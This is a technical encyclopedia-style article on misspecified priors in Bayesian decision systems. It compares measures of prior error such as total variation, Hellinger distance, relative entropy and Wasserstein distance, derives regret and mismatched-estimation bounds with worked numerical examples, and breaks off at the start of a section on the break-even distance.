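# Prior misspecification in Bayesian decision systems: when a prior is too wrong to trust

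## Priors in decision systems and three ways they can be wrong

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing actions under uncertainty. A system that follows it starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the ways its environment might be. It revises those probabilities as data come in and takes the action with the best expected result. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, lists cosmology, medical decision-making and the epidemiology of COVID-19 among the uses of Bayesian methods. A prior is misspecified when it matches the actual environment badly, and a system with such a prior can do worse than one with no prior.

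Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gave the theory its standard foundation. He describes a person who faces a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. The person chooses among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state, as a bet assigns a payoff to every horse that might win. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, restate his main theorem: a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates exactly when the person ranks acts by expected utility, under a single probability distribution and a bounded utility scale. They also find it curious that Savage did not discuss how to choose a prior. The theorem implies that a person whose preferences satisfy the postulates has a prior, but not that the prior is a good one.

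### From prior to action

The designer of a system first lists the hypotheses, meaning the environments that the system might face, and gives each hypothesis h a prior probability q(h). These probabilities sum to one and together form the assumed prior, Q. Each hypothesis also needs a likelihood, p(x | h), which is the probability it gives to the data x. Once the data are in, Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

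```
q(h | x) = p(x | h) q(h) / Σ p(x | h') q(h')
```

The sum runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posterior add up to one. A hypothesis gains probability if it gave the data a higher probability than the prior-weighted average over all the hypotheses. Otherwise its probability falls or stays the same. When the unknown is continuous, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

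The last component is a loss L(a, h), which measures how bad action a is when h is the true environment. A utility is a loss with the sign reversed. The system takes the action that minimizes the posterior expected loss, Σ L(a, h) q(h | x). Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, call this the rational coherent approach, following Savage's axioms, and point out that it assumes perfect precision in the prior and the likelihood. Some systems deliberately depart from this rule. Thompson sampling, a popular method for systems that act repeatedly, draws one environment at random from the posterior and takes the best action in that environment, so the system keeps trying actions whose losses are still uncertain.

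Regret is the payoff lost compared with the best available action or rule. It depends on the true environment, whereas the system computes its expected loss from its own posterior. A system with a bad prior can therefore compute a small expected loss even when its regret is large.

### The running example

A system estimates an unknown quantity from an instrument's readings. Its assumed prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so it initially assigns about 95% probability to values between −2 and 2. The instrument takes four independent readings, each equal to the true value plus normal noise with variance 1. The true value is 3, and the readings happen to average exactly 3.

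With a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior is also normal, and the arithmetic is easiest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has precision 1 and each reading adds another 1. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the sample mean, each weighted by its precision:

```
posterior precision = 1 + 4 = 5, so the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2
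posterior mean      = (1 × 0 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 2.4
```

The prior has the same effect as one extra reading of 0. Suppose the system must report an estimate and its loss is the squared error. The posterior mean minimizes expected loss, so the system reports 2.4. Its expected loss is the posterior variance, 0.2. The actual loss is (3 − 2.4)² = 0.36. Reporting the true value, 3, would have given zero loss, so the regret is also 0.36.

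The example sets the sample mean equal to the true value, 3, so that the prior is the only source of error. Real averages of four such readings would scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Later calculations use the example to find how much worse the estimate is with the prior than without it, how many readings it takes for that difference to fade, whether the mismatch could be detected from the readings alone, and how far the estimate moves under other priors.

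### Three failures

"The prior is wrong" can mean three different things, and a criterion that suits one of them may be useless for another.

Sometimes environments come from a population. For example, a news website meets a series of new users whose tastes follow some true distribution P, while its recommendation algorithm uses an assumed prior Q. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. They study the general case, in which an environment comes from P, the system acts in it for a fixed number of steps (the horizon) with a different prior, and its score is the expected total reward. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) contains a formal version in which P and Q may give the unknown environment different distributions, but agree on the probability of everything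 else once the environment is fixed. The data follow P and the system updates with Q. In this setting it makes sense to ask how far apart P and Q are, and how much reward the system loses on average because of the difference.

The average matters here because a system with a correct prior can still do badly on a single draw. Suppose the quantities in the running example really did come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that P and Q were identical. About one draw in 370 would still be at least 3 away from the mean, and the system would do badly on that draw.

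In other problems there is only one environment, and it isn't drawn from a population. The speed of light, for example, has a single fixed value. A "true distribution" can still be defined by putting all its weight on that value, but comparing P with Q is then uninformative. As *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out, any prior that leaves room for uncertainty is misspecified when the true parameter is fixed. This applies equally to a prior centred on the truth and one centred far from it. It is more useful to ask how much weight the prior gives to the true environment or, when the unknown is continuous and each exact value has probability zero, to values close to the true one.

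The running example is of this kind. Its prior puts a probability of about 0.0009 on the interval from 2.9 to 3.1, which is low but enough for the four readings to raise it to about 0.07. A prior that puts some weight above zero on the true environment is said to contain a grain of truth. Simchowitz and colleagues write that this suffices for problems with a very long horizon, because Bayesian algorithms should then converge to the best policy. They find the condition uninformative for short horizons. For example, a website may get only a few chances before the user leaves, so it matters a good deal whether the prior gave the right description of that user a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

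The worst case is a prior that gives the true environment zero weight. If the designer of the measuring system had cut the prior off at 2, believing larger values impossible, every value near 3 would have zero prior weight, and Bayes' rule would keep that weight at zero whatever the readings were. Sumpter gives an example from football. An observer estimates a team's chance of scoring with its next shot as the share of its previous shots that went in. After two misses the estimate is 0/2 = 0, so the observer has ruled out a goal from the third shot. Sumpter's remedy is to spread belief over a range of scoring rates instead of settling on one.

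In large problems this failure is hard to avoid, since nobody can list every environment. Watson and Holmes use the term "D-open" for decision problems in which the true model lies outside what the decision maker can describe. The truth has zero prior weight under any hypothesis list that omits it, so measuring that weight doesn't help in such a problem. The remaining question is whether some hypothesis on the list is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand.

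### A wrong prior and a wrong likelihood

All three failures concern the weights on the hypotheses. A system can also go wrong because the hypotheses assign the wrong probabilities to the data. Suppose the instrument in the running example always reads 1 too high and the designer does not know it. The readings then centre on 4. More readings make the system increasingly certain of a value near 4, and no reasonable prior for the quantity would fix that. With the original instrument and prior, more readings pull the estimate toward 3.

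Wrong priors and wrong likelihoods are usually treated separately because, in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows. For this reason, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) calls a wrong likelihood "somewhat more troublesome" than a wrong prior in such models. How troublesome it is depends on the decision. Watson and Holmes imagine a statistician who fits a normal distribution to exponentially distributed data. With a large sample, the estimate of the mean may suffer very little, but the estimated probability that the next observation falls in a particular interval may be far off.

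The boundary between prior and likelihood is also less firm than the formula suggests. According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), de Finetti, the founder of the subjective school, used "prior" for every probability assignment based on information from outside the data, including the likelihood. The boundary also blurs in regressions with very many coefficients. *Parametric Mean-Field empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear regression* (2026) studies the case where the likelihood is correct but the coefficients come from a distribution outside the assumed family of priors. The resulting limits resemble the classical ones for a wrong likelihood. A plausible explanation is that the method estimates the prior from the data, so the prior partly takes on the role of a likelihood.

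In what follows a misspecified prior means wrong weights with a correct likelihood, except where the text says otherwise.

### The subjectivist objection

Some of the founders of Bayesian statistics would not have accepted the idea of a wrong prior. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) holds that prior probabilities express one's own belief, "which cannot be unknown to oneself". On this view, there is no correct distribution outside a person's beliefs that the prior could fail to match. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, similarly describes de Finetti as holding that probabilities are coherent degrees of expectation and that no objective interpretation of them makes sense.

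Subjectivists do recognise one kind of mistake, which is incoherence. A person's probabilities are incoherent if an opponent could use them to set up a combination of bets on which the person is certain to lose. In an example of inconsistency from Savage, someone considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also considers four or five heads in the five tosses more probable than heads on both of the first two. The equal probabilities imply 6/32 for the first event and 8/32 for the second, so the person has to change at least one of these opinions, but can't use the theory to decide which. The prior in the running example is coherent, even though the true value of the quantity is 3. Savage calls his theory "a code of consistency for the person applying it, not a system of predictions", and he suspects that reasonable people can have differences over probabilities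 that, like differences in taste, can't be settled by argument.

Sumpter has recently raised a related problem for measuring how wrong a prior is, asking what the distance between a degree of belief and an "objective" probability could be. If the objective probability is for a single shot at goal, it is 0 or 1, and the comparison is trivial. If it is a frequency in some chosen class of shots, the comparison is between one model and another. Without a chosen class, there is no number to compare with. He concludes that the question of convergence on reality "never gets set up".

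A decision rule can be scored even if a belief cannot. In Savage's scheme, an act assigns a consequence to every state, and one state is the true one, so what a person receives depends on the act and the true state. Belief affects the result only through the choice of act, so an entirely coherent person can still lose money.

De Finetti's paper even supplies the formula. He writes r(F, δ) for the risk of a decision rule δ, its expected loss when F is the true distribution of the data. To compare two rules on behalf of some individual, he averages the risk of each over that individual's prior and prefers the rule with the smaller average. He does this for several people with conflicting priors at once, in search of rules that all of them could accept. Nothing in the arithmetic requires the averaging distribution to be anybody's opinion. If δ_Q is the rule that a system derives from its assumed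 prior Q, then its score under the true distribution of environments P is

```
score of δ_Q = ∫ r(F, δ_Q) dP(F)
```

and where there is a single true environment F, the score is simply r(F, δ_Q). *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) describes an estimator with this kind of weakness. It rests on a subjective prior and has a somewhat smaller variance than its rival, but it is badly biased if a moderate correlation that the prior leaves out is present after all. Whether anyone sincerely held that prior makes no difference to the bias.

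The objection also assumes that people know their own beliefs exactly, which neither founder quite claimed. Savage admitted that he could only roughly determine his probability for a Democratic victory in the next presidential election. Watson and Holmes cite de Finetti's view that any opinion is only vaguely acceptable, and that one should find out what happens when the initial opinion changes a little. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) argues that people use Bayes' rule because they cannot write down the right posterior directly from the data, so it is hard to see why they should be able to write down an unassailable prior. The objection is even weaker for software, where the designer may have chosen the prior for convenience without believing it.

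Sumpter's argument does place a condition on the reply, since a score needs either a P or a true environment, and someone has to specify it. He describes the case of a chosen class as a comparison of one model with another, but that is the comparison the operator of a news website wants when it checks the algorithm's prior against the record of past users. The case he calls trivial, where a single fact is true, is the situation in the running example, where the value is 3 and the estimate is 2.4. Both comparisons are well defined for an evaluator who has the records or knows the value, but the system itself usually has neither when it acts.

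## Measuring the gap between the assumed prior and the truth

An evaluator who knows the true distribution P, or the one true environment, must still choose how to measure its distance from the assumed prior Q. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, compare ten measures and show that the choice matters, because a sequence of distributions can converge under one measure but not another. Five of these measures, or closely related ones, appear repeatedly in work on wrong priors.

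In this test case, the system uses the prior from the running example, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but measures a long series of quantities instead of one. The true distribution P of these quantities is also normal with variance 1, but its mean is 1 in one version of the test and 3 in the other.

### Differences in probability

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

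```
TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(h) − q(h)|
```

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and Q has mean 0. If P has mean 1, the event with the largest difference is "the quantity exceeds 0.5". P gives it a probability of 69% and Q gives it 31%, so the distance is 0.38. If P has mean 3, the event is "the quantity exceeds 1.5", the probabilities are 93% and 7%, and the distance is 0.87.

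Total variation depends only on how much probability is misplaced, not on how far it is misplaced. Moving the means from 10 apart to 100 apart raises it by less than one in a million. It also barely distinguishes an event with very small probability under Q from one with zero probability.

The Hellinger distance, H, is based on the square roots of the probabilities. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, scale it to run from 0 to 1:

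```
H²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(p(h) q(h))
```

Hellinger distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.34 and 0.82 for the two test cases. Gibbs and Su omit the scaling, so their version goes up to √2. Hellinger distance is insensitive to much the same differences as total variation, but it is easier to compute for environments with many independent parts, because 1 − H² for the whole is the product of the 1 − H² values for the parts. It also bounds total variation, which is at least H² and at most H√(2 − H²). For means 3 apart, these bounds are 0.68 and 0.95, and the actual total variation is 0.87.

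### Ratios of probability

Relative entropy is the average, over environments drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between true and assumed probability:

```
D(P‖Q) = Σ p(h) ln( p(h) / q(h) )
```

The relative entropy D(P‖Q) between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference between their means, so differences of 1 and 3 give 0.5 and 4.5 nats (natural-log units). Jewson and colleagues explain relative entropy through a forecaster whose loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. D(P‖Q) is the average extra loss from announcing Q when P is true. This loss has no upper limit, so relative entropy is very sensitive to events that Q makes too improbable. It does not depend on how Q divides probability among environments that never occur under P, but any probability Q gives them leaves less for the environments that do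 occur.

The order of the two distributions matters in D(P‖Q). Suppose both have mean 0, but P has a standard deviation of 2 and Q has a standard deviation of 1, so the prior is overconfident. D(P‖Q) is then 0.81. If the standard deviations are swapped, so the prior is too vague, D(P‖Q) is 0.32. Total variation is the same in both cases.

Relative entropy also adds up over independent parts, so a large value can come from one bad error or from many small ones. Ten independent quantities, each with a prior mean off by 1, give a total of 5 nats, more than a single quantity off by 3. Jewson and colleagues regard large values as almost inevitable in high-dimensional problems.

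The largest density ratio, M, is the maximum of p(h)/q(h). No event is more than M times as probable under P as under Q. Relative entropy is an average of log-ratios, so it cannot exceed ln M. In both test cases M is infinite. With means 3 apart, the ratio is about 90 at the value 3 and about 36,000 at the value 5, and it keeps growing. M does not account for how rarely P produces such values. It is also sensitive to the tails of the prior. If Q had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, with its mean still 3 too low, the ratio would never exceed 9.

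### Distances between environments

None of the measures so far takes account of whether two environments resemble each other. The Wasserstein distance does. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn Q into P:

```
W(P, Q) = min E|X − Y|,  over all ways of pairing a draw X from P with a draw Y from Q
```

Two normal distributions with the same variance differ only by a shift, so the Wasserstein distance between them is the difference in their means, here 1 and 3. Unlike total variation, it grows without limit as the means move apart. It requires a defined distance between environments, and it depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100 and leaves the other measures unchanged.

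### How the measures disagree

Suppose Q gives zero weight to a region with a true probability of 1% and has the right proportions everywhere else. Total variation is only 0.01, so the prior looks good, but relative entropy is infinite. If Q gives the region a weight of one in a million instead, total variation is still about 0.01, while relative entropy drops to 0.08. The exact zero causes the infinite value, and it is also the error that Bayes' rule cannot correct.

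Two distributions can be close in total variation but far apart in Wasserstein distance, or the reverse. Gibbs and Su repeat an example in which Q puts all its probability on 0, while P puts 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on the point n. As n grows, total variation falls to zero, but the Wasserstein distance is always 1. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example of the reverse, comparing the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1 with a density that ripples around it, 1 + sin(2πnx). With 100 ripples, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0016, because probability has to move only from each peak to the next trough. Total variation is 0.32 however many ripples there are.

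Between total variation and relative entropy there is a general relation, Pinsker's inequality:

```
TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 )
```

With means 1 apart the right-hand side is √0.25 = 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.38. With means 3 apart it is √2.25 = 1.5, which is true but useless, since total variation never exceeds 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that the inequality is vacuous once relative entropy reaches 2, and gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as the better choice there:

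```
TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − exp(−D(P‖Q)) )
```

For two normal distributions with unit variance and means 3 apart, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives an upper bound of 0.994 on the total variation distance. This is below the maximum possible distance of 1 but well above the actual distance of 0.87. Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound when the gap is small, and according to *On f-Divergences* (2018), its constant is the best possible.

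A small relative entropy therefore guarantees a small total variation distance. The converse fails for the prior with the 1% hole, and it needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the density ratio p/q. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) gives an upper bound on relative entropy when the total variation distance and the limits on that ratio are known.

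| Measure | Means 1 apart | Means 3 apart | 1% region with zero weight | One true environment with prior weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 1 − w |
| Hellinger (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.07 | √(1 − √w) |
| Relative entropy, D(P‖Q) | 0.5 | 4.5 | infinite | ln(1/w) |
| Largest density ratio | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1/w |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 3 | depends on where the region lies | average distance of Q from the truth |

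### One true environment

The last column of the table covers the case of a single true environment, where P puts all its weight on one hypothesis and Q gives that hypothesis a weight w. In the website example, the prior may give the right description of a user a probability of one in ten or one in a million. Total variation barely differs between these priors, at 0.9 for the first and 0.999999 for the second. The log measure, ln(1/w), is 2.3 for the first and 13.8 for the second. It is the natural scale for a system that learns, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so each new piece of evidence adds to the log odds. A system with the second prior needs about 11.5 nats more evidence to reach the same odds on the truth.

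For a continuous unknown, w must be the prior weight on a small interval around the truth. In the running example, the prior puts weight 0.0009 on the interval from 2.9 to 3.1, which gives 7.0 nats. A prior with the same variance but centred on 3 puts weight 0.08 on that interval, which gives 2.5 nats. Halving the interval's width adds about 0.7 nats to both figures, so neither means much alone, but the difference of 4.5 nats hardly changes.

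The Wasserstein distance, here the average distance from the true value of 3, separates these two priors without needing an interval. It is 3.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. But a third prior that puts all its weight on 2.5 looks better than both, at 0.5, even though no reading could change it. If a system will keep learning, its prior should be judged by the weight it puts on and around the truth.

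### Which losses each measure controls

Each measure gives an upper bound on the change in a fixed action's expected loss when P replaces Q, but only for certain kinds of loss. Xu (2020) derives several of these bounds in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*.

If an action's loss always lies within a range of width r, its expected losses under P and Q differ by at most r times the total variation distance. For example, suppose the loss is 1 when the quantity exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. With means 3 apart, the expected loss is 0.07 under Q and 0.93 under P, a difference equal to the total variation distance. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that a small Hellinger distance also keeps expectations close.

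The Wasserstein distance limits how much the expected loss can differ between Q and P when the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than a fixed amount for each unit of change in the unknown. Absolute error is one such loss. If a system reports 0, its expected absolute error is 0.8 under the assumed prior Q and 3.0 under the true distribution P. The difference of 2.2 is within the Wasserstein distance of 3.

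Relative entropy equals the excess expected loss under logarithmic loss. Through Pinsker's inequality, it also bounds the excess for bounded losses, and Xu extends this to unbounded losses that seldom take extreme values. For any nonnegative loss, the density ratio M guarantees that the expected loss under P is at most M times the expected loss under Q.

The running example uses squared error, which is neither bounded nor Lipschitz when the unknown quantity can take any value. If a system reports 0, its average squared error is 1 under Q and 10 under P, a difference of 9, far above the Wasserstein limit. If the quantity and the estimates lie in a known finite interval, squared error is both bounded and Lipschitz, so both limits apply.

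Jewson and colleagues argue that total variation should be the standard criterion when the aim is a good decision, because the losses in real decisions are often bounded. Relative entropy, by contrast, depends heavily on the probabilities of rare events, which are hard to judge. They concede that explicit formulas for total variation are rare. Their argument is about models of data, and it applies well to a prior that the system uses for a single decision but less well to one that it will update many times, because total variation is almost the same whether the prior gives the truth a small weight or none.

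### Why a distance can mislead about decisions

All these limits apply to the expected loss of one action at a time, but a choice depends on the difference between actions. Suppose the news website must choose between two articles, and both have click rates 30 percentage points higher on busy days. Busy days are 10% of all days, but the website's prior gives them a probability of 90%. The prior is otherwise correct, and its total variation distance from the truth is 0.8. The website overestimates both click rates by the same amount, 24 points, so it still picks the right article and its regret is zero.

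Now suppose that 51% of readers click only on politics and 49% only on sport, and the prior swaps these two figures. The total variation distance is 0.02, and the website shows the sports article, losing two clicks per hundred readers. The loss has to be small because the distance is small and the payoff is bounded. But the first prior loses no clicks, even though its total variation distance from the truth is forty times larger.

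Xu's distance is the largest error in expected loss over all available actions, which ties it more closely to the decision. It is zero if P and Q differ only in ways that don't affect any action's loss. But it includes errors that all actions share, so it is 0.24 for the website that is wrong about busy days. To predict the choice, an evaluator has to compare the error in the difference between two actions' expected losses with the true difference.

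A shared error is harmless only if the system doesn't learn from the results. If a website's system wrongly assumes that today is a busy day, it will attribute a click to the day rather than the article and learn too little about the article.

### Whether anyone can observe the gap

Computing any of these measures requires P or the true environment. We can estimate P from records of many environments that come from the same source. In the simplest case, there are k possible environments and each one drawn is fully visible afterwards. Xu uses a known result that the average total variation distance between P and the frequencies in n independent draws is at most ½√(k/n). For a website with 100 kinds of user, this bound is 0.05 after 10,000 users.

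The gap is harder to measure from a record of draws when environments are continuous. A record of n draws puts all its probability on n points, to which a smooth P assigns zero probability, so the total variation distance between them is 1 however large n is. The Wasserstein distance shrinks as n grows, but slowly if environments have many dimensions. For environments described by m numbers, the upper bound that Xu uses falls as n^(−1/m) when m is at least 3, so with ten numbers, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many draws.

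Usually the environments are not fully visible either. The website records users' clicks, not their tastes, and one observation per user is not enough to show how tastes vary. For example, everybody in one population might click half the time, while in another, half the users always click and the rest never do. These two populations are at the maximum total variation distance of 1, but if the website shows each user one article, it records 50% clicks in both. If it shows each user two articles, 25% of users click twice in the first population and 50% in the second.

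Simchowitz and colleagues analyse systems that estimate P from such partial records, using at least two steps per environment. When rewards are normal and P is a normal distribution with unknown correlations between the actions, the number of environments that guarantees a total variation distance of ε grows as the fourth power of the number of actions, divided by ε². In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per environment, a system that had explored for 5,000 environments then did about as well as one with the true prior. A system that estimated only the average rewards, ignoring the correlations, levelled off well below that.

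These guarantees assume that P belongs to the chosen family of distributions and does not change. The required numbers also contain a constant that depends on P, so a designer cannot work out in advance how many environments will be enough.

With a single environment, there are no frequencies to compare the prior with. The relevant number is w, the prior weight on the truth. The system can't compute w because it has the weight of every hypothesis but can't determine with certainty which one is true. Updating doesn't solve this, since the posterior weights depend on the same prior. Surprising data can be a reason to doubt the prior, but the system can't calculate w from them.

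A designer can limit the gap in advance, for example by spreading the prior equally over N hypotheses. The gap ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the true hypothesis, is then ln N whichever hypothesis is true, or 13.8 nats for a million hypotheses. This limit holds only if the true environment is among the hypotheses, and the designer cannot determine that by inspecting the prior.

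## The cost in a single decision, and when a prior is worse than none

The total variation distance between the assumed prior Q and the true distribution P limits how much expected payoff a system can lose by acting on Q. The limit applies to one decision at a time. Systems that act repeatedly need other bounds, because their choices affect the data they receive.

### The 2ε bound

Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and write ε for the total variation distance between P and Q. Let a_P be the action with the highest expected utility under P, and a_Q the action with the highest expected utility under Q. The system takes a_Q, and its expected regret splits into three differences:

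```
E_P[u(a_P)] − E_P[u(a_Q)]
    =  ( E_P[u(a_P)] − E_Q[u(a_P)] )      at most ε
     + ( E_Q[u(a_P)] − E_Q[u(a_Q)] )      at most 0, because a_Q is best under Q
     + ( E_Q[u(a_Q)] − E_P[u(a_Q)] )      at most ε
    ≤  2ε
```

The factor of 2 appears because the system can underrate the best action by ε and also overrate its own choice by ε. Xu proves a general version for other losses, which replaces ε with any bound on how much a decision rule's expected loss can change between P and Q.

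The same argument applies to decisions made after seeing data. Instead of a single action, the system chooses a rule that assigns an action to every possible data set, and the relevant distance is between the joint distributions of environment and data. If the likelihood is correct, this distance equals the distance between the priors, because each joint distribution is its prior multiplied by the same p(x | h). The bound therefore stays at 2ε however much data the system collects, even where the actual loss shrinks.

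A system can lose the full 2ε, as a small change to the example of 51% politics readers and 49% sport readers shows. Suppose the website's prior gives each group 50%, instead of swapping the two figures, and the system breaks the tie in favour of sport. The total variation distance is 0.01. The sport article gets 49 clicks per hundred readers, while the politics article would have got 51, so the expected loss is 0.02 clicks per reader. If the prior gave sport 50.01%, the system would choose sport without a tie, and the loss would still be almost twice the distance.

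The bound is informative only if ε is below one half, because no decision can lose more than 1 on this scale. For two normal distributions with variance 1, the bound is 0.77 when their means are 1 apart. When the means are 3 apart, it is 1.73, which is above the maximum possible loss. If there is a single true environment, the bound is informative only if the prior gives that environment more than half its weight.

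Without a limit on losses, no such bound exists. Suppose an accident has a probability of 1% under P, and Q gives it zero probability but is otherwise correct, so the distance ε is 0.01. Protection costs 1, and an accident without protection costs K. A system that relies on Q never buys protection, so its expected loss under P is 0.01K. For the same ε, this exceeds the price of protection by 9 if K is 1,000 and by 9,999 if K is a million.

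The bound also applies only to the average loss over all possible data, so the expected loss after a particular result can exceed it. Suppose a condition affects 1% of patients, but a diagnostic system's prior gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false positive for 0.1% of healthy patients. A correct diagnosis has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0. After a positive result, the true probability of the condition is 91%, but the system computes 1% and diagnoses the patient as healthy. The expected loss for patients who test positive is 0.82, but they make up only 1.1% of all patients, so the average loss is 0.009, which is within the bound of 0.02.

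### An exact formula for squared error

The 2ε bound does not cover the unbounded squared error in the running example. Xu derives a limit for this case from the chi-square divergence, which is the average of (p/q)² under Q, minus 1. With four readings and normal distributions of variance 1, the limit on excess error is 0.74 when the means are 1 apart and 51 when they are 3 apart. The actual excess errors are 0.04 and 0.36.

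An exact formula is available when the noise is Gaussian. Verdú (2009), in *Mismatched estimation and relative entropy*, a conference paper with a journal version from 2010, considers a quantity that comes from P while the estimator assumes Q. The excess error is the mean squared error of this estimator minus that of an estimator with the correct prior. Its integral over all signal-to-noise ratios is twice the relative entropy:

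```
D(P‖Q) = ½ ∫₀^∞ [ mse_Q(γ) − mse_P(γ) ] dγ
```

The signal-to-noise ratio γ here is the precision of the data, which is 4 for the four readings in the running example.

The formula is easy to check for two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and d. The posterior mean under P is the best possible estimate, and its error is uncorrelated with anything computed from the data. The excess error is therefore the average squared difference between the two estimates:

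```
estimate under Q:   γx̄ / (1 + γ)
estimate under P:   (γx̄ + d) / (1 + γ)
excess error:       d² / (1 + γ)²
half its integral:  ½ ∫₀^∞ d² / (1 + γ)² dγ = d²/2
```

Half the area under the excess-error curve equals the relative entropy between the two distributions. With d = 3, the excess error is 9 before any readings, 0.36 after four and 0.09 after nine, and half the area is 4.5 nats.

The formula also holds up to a finite ratio if the relative entropy between the two distributions of the data replaces D(P‖Q). After four readings, this relative entropy is 3.6 nats, or 80% of D(P‖Q). The excess error at any ratio is therefore twice the rate at which this relative entropy grows with the ratio. *Mismatched Estimation in Large Linear Systems* (Ma, Baron and Beirami, 2015) gives this version without the factor of 2, but the normal example shows that it is needed.

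Relative entropy thus fixes the total excess error over all noise levels but not its distribution among them. A prior that is overconfident about an otherwise correct mean has a different profile from one with a wrong mean. Suppose P has a standard deviation of 2, Q has a standard deviation of 1, and both have mean 0. The excess error is then

```
9γ / ( (1 + γ)² (1 + 4γ) )
```

which is zero without readings, because both estimators guess 0, and about 0.085 after four. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that the prior is too vague, the excess after four readings is only 0.025. Half the integrals are 0.81 and 0.32 nats, the two values of relative entropy for overconfidence and vagueness.

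Like the 2ε bound, Verdú's formula describes averages. *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2011) gives the difference between the formula's two sides in a single run. The difference has mean zero and depends on the gap between the two estimates as the data come in. For means 3 apart, its standard deviation over all signal-to-noise ratios is 3 nats, against a relative entropy of 4.5 nats. The squared errors from a single run are therefore a poor measure of how wrong the prior is.

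### Discrete data and larger problems

Many systems receive discrete data, such as clicks, rather than Gaussian readings. *Mutual Information, Relative Entropy, and Estimation in the Poisson Channel* (2011) gives a counterpart of Verdú's formula for counts of random events. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (Gorle and Weissman, 2026) extends it to any discrete channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. A channel is a table of output probabilities for each input, so it serves as the likelihood. For the website, the input is the type of user and the output is whether they click.

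A discrete channel need not have a natural signal-to-noise ratio. Gorle and Weissman vary the observation budget instead, meaning the expected number of observations, while the actual number follows a Poisson distribution around it. They also replace squared error with logarithmic loss for predicting one further observation. If Q gives some weight to every input that can occur under P, then

```
D(P_γ‖Q_γ) = ∫₀^γ (excess prediction loss at budget b) db
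```

where P_γ and Q_γ are the distributions of the data under the two priors when the budget is γ. At each budget, the excess loss is the average relative entropy between the prediction from the correct prior and the prediction from the assumed one.

Suppose one type of user clicks 80% of the time and another type 20%. The types are equally common, but the prior gives the first type a probability of only 10%. Before any observations, the correct prediction is a 50% chance of a click, but the system predicts 26%. The wrong prior adds 0.13 nats to the expected loss of this prediction. The total added loss cannot exceed D(P‖Q), which is 0.51 nats, however many observations the system makes.

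Gorle and Weissman explain the limit with a conservation law. When only the prior is wrong, D(P‖Q) equals the relative entropy between the data distributions plus the average relative entropy between the two posteriors. As the budget grows, the first term cannot fall, so the average gap between the posteriors cannot grow. They add that the posteriors can still move apart after a particular observation. If both types of user clicked equally often, the data would not distinguish them, so the posterior would remain as wrong as the prior, but the click predictions would be correct from the start.

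This pattern can fail when the likelihood is wrong. The system can then move further from the correct posterior with every observation, and the errors in its prior and likelihood can cancel in its predictions. Suppose 70% of users are of the first type, but the website assumes 30% are and also swaps the two types' click rates. It then assigns the correct probabilities to clicks but misidentifies the users' types.

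Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, use the Gaussian formula to evaluate models that generate images or text by removing noise in steps. The model's learned distribution takes the place of Q. Half the model's squared denoising error, integrated over signal-to-noise ratios, equals its expected logarithmic loss on the real data. The equality is exact only if the model's estimates at every noise level fit a single joint distribution, which training does not enforce.

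The excess error can be larger when a system estimates many unknowns together. Ma and colleagues study measurements that are noisy weighted sums of many unknowns. The error in each estimate then acts as extra noise in the others. With one measurement for every five unknowns, the effective noise variance is the instrument's noise variance plus five times the mean squared error of the estimates. A wrong prior increases that error, and the resulting noise increases it further.

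In one of their examples, 10% of the unknowns are 1 and the rest are 0, but the prior assumes that 20% are 1. This mismatch raises the effective noise variance from 0.34 to about 0.40 and the mean squared error from about 0.062 to 0.074. They acknowledge that the calculation relies on a method from statistical physics that lacks a rigorous justification.

### The break-even distance

A designer who does not know P cannot use it to replace a doubtful prior, so the practical alternative is to use no prior. In the running example, the system would then report the average of the readings.

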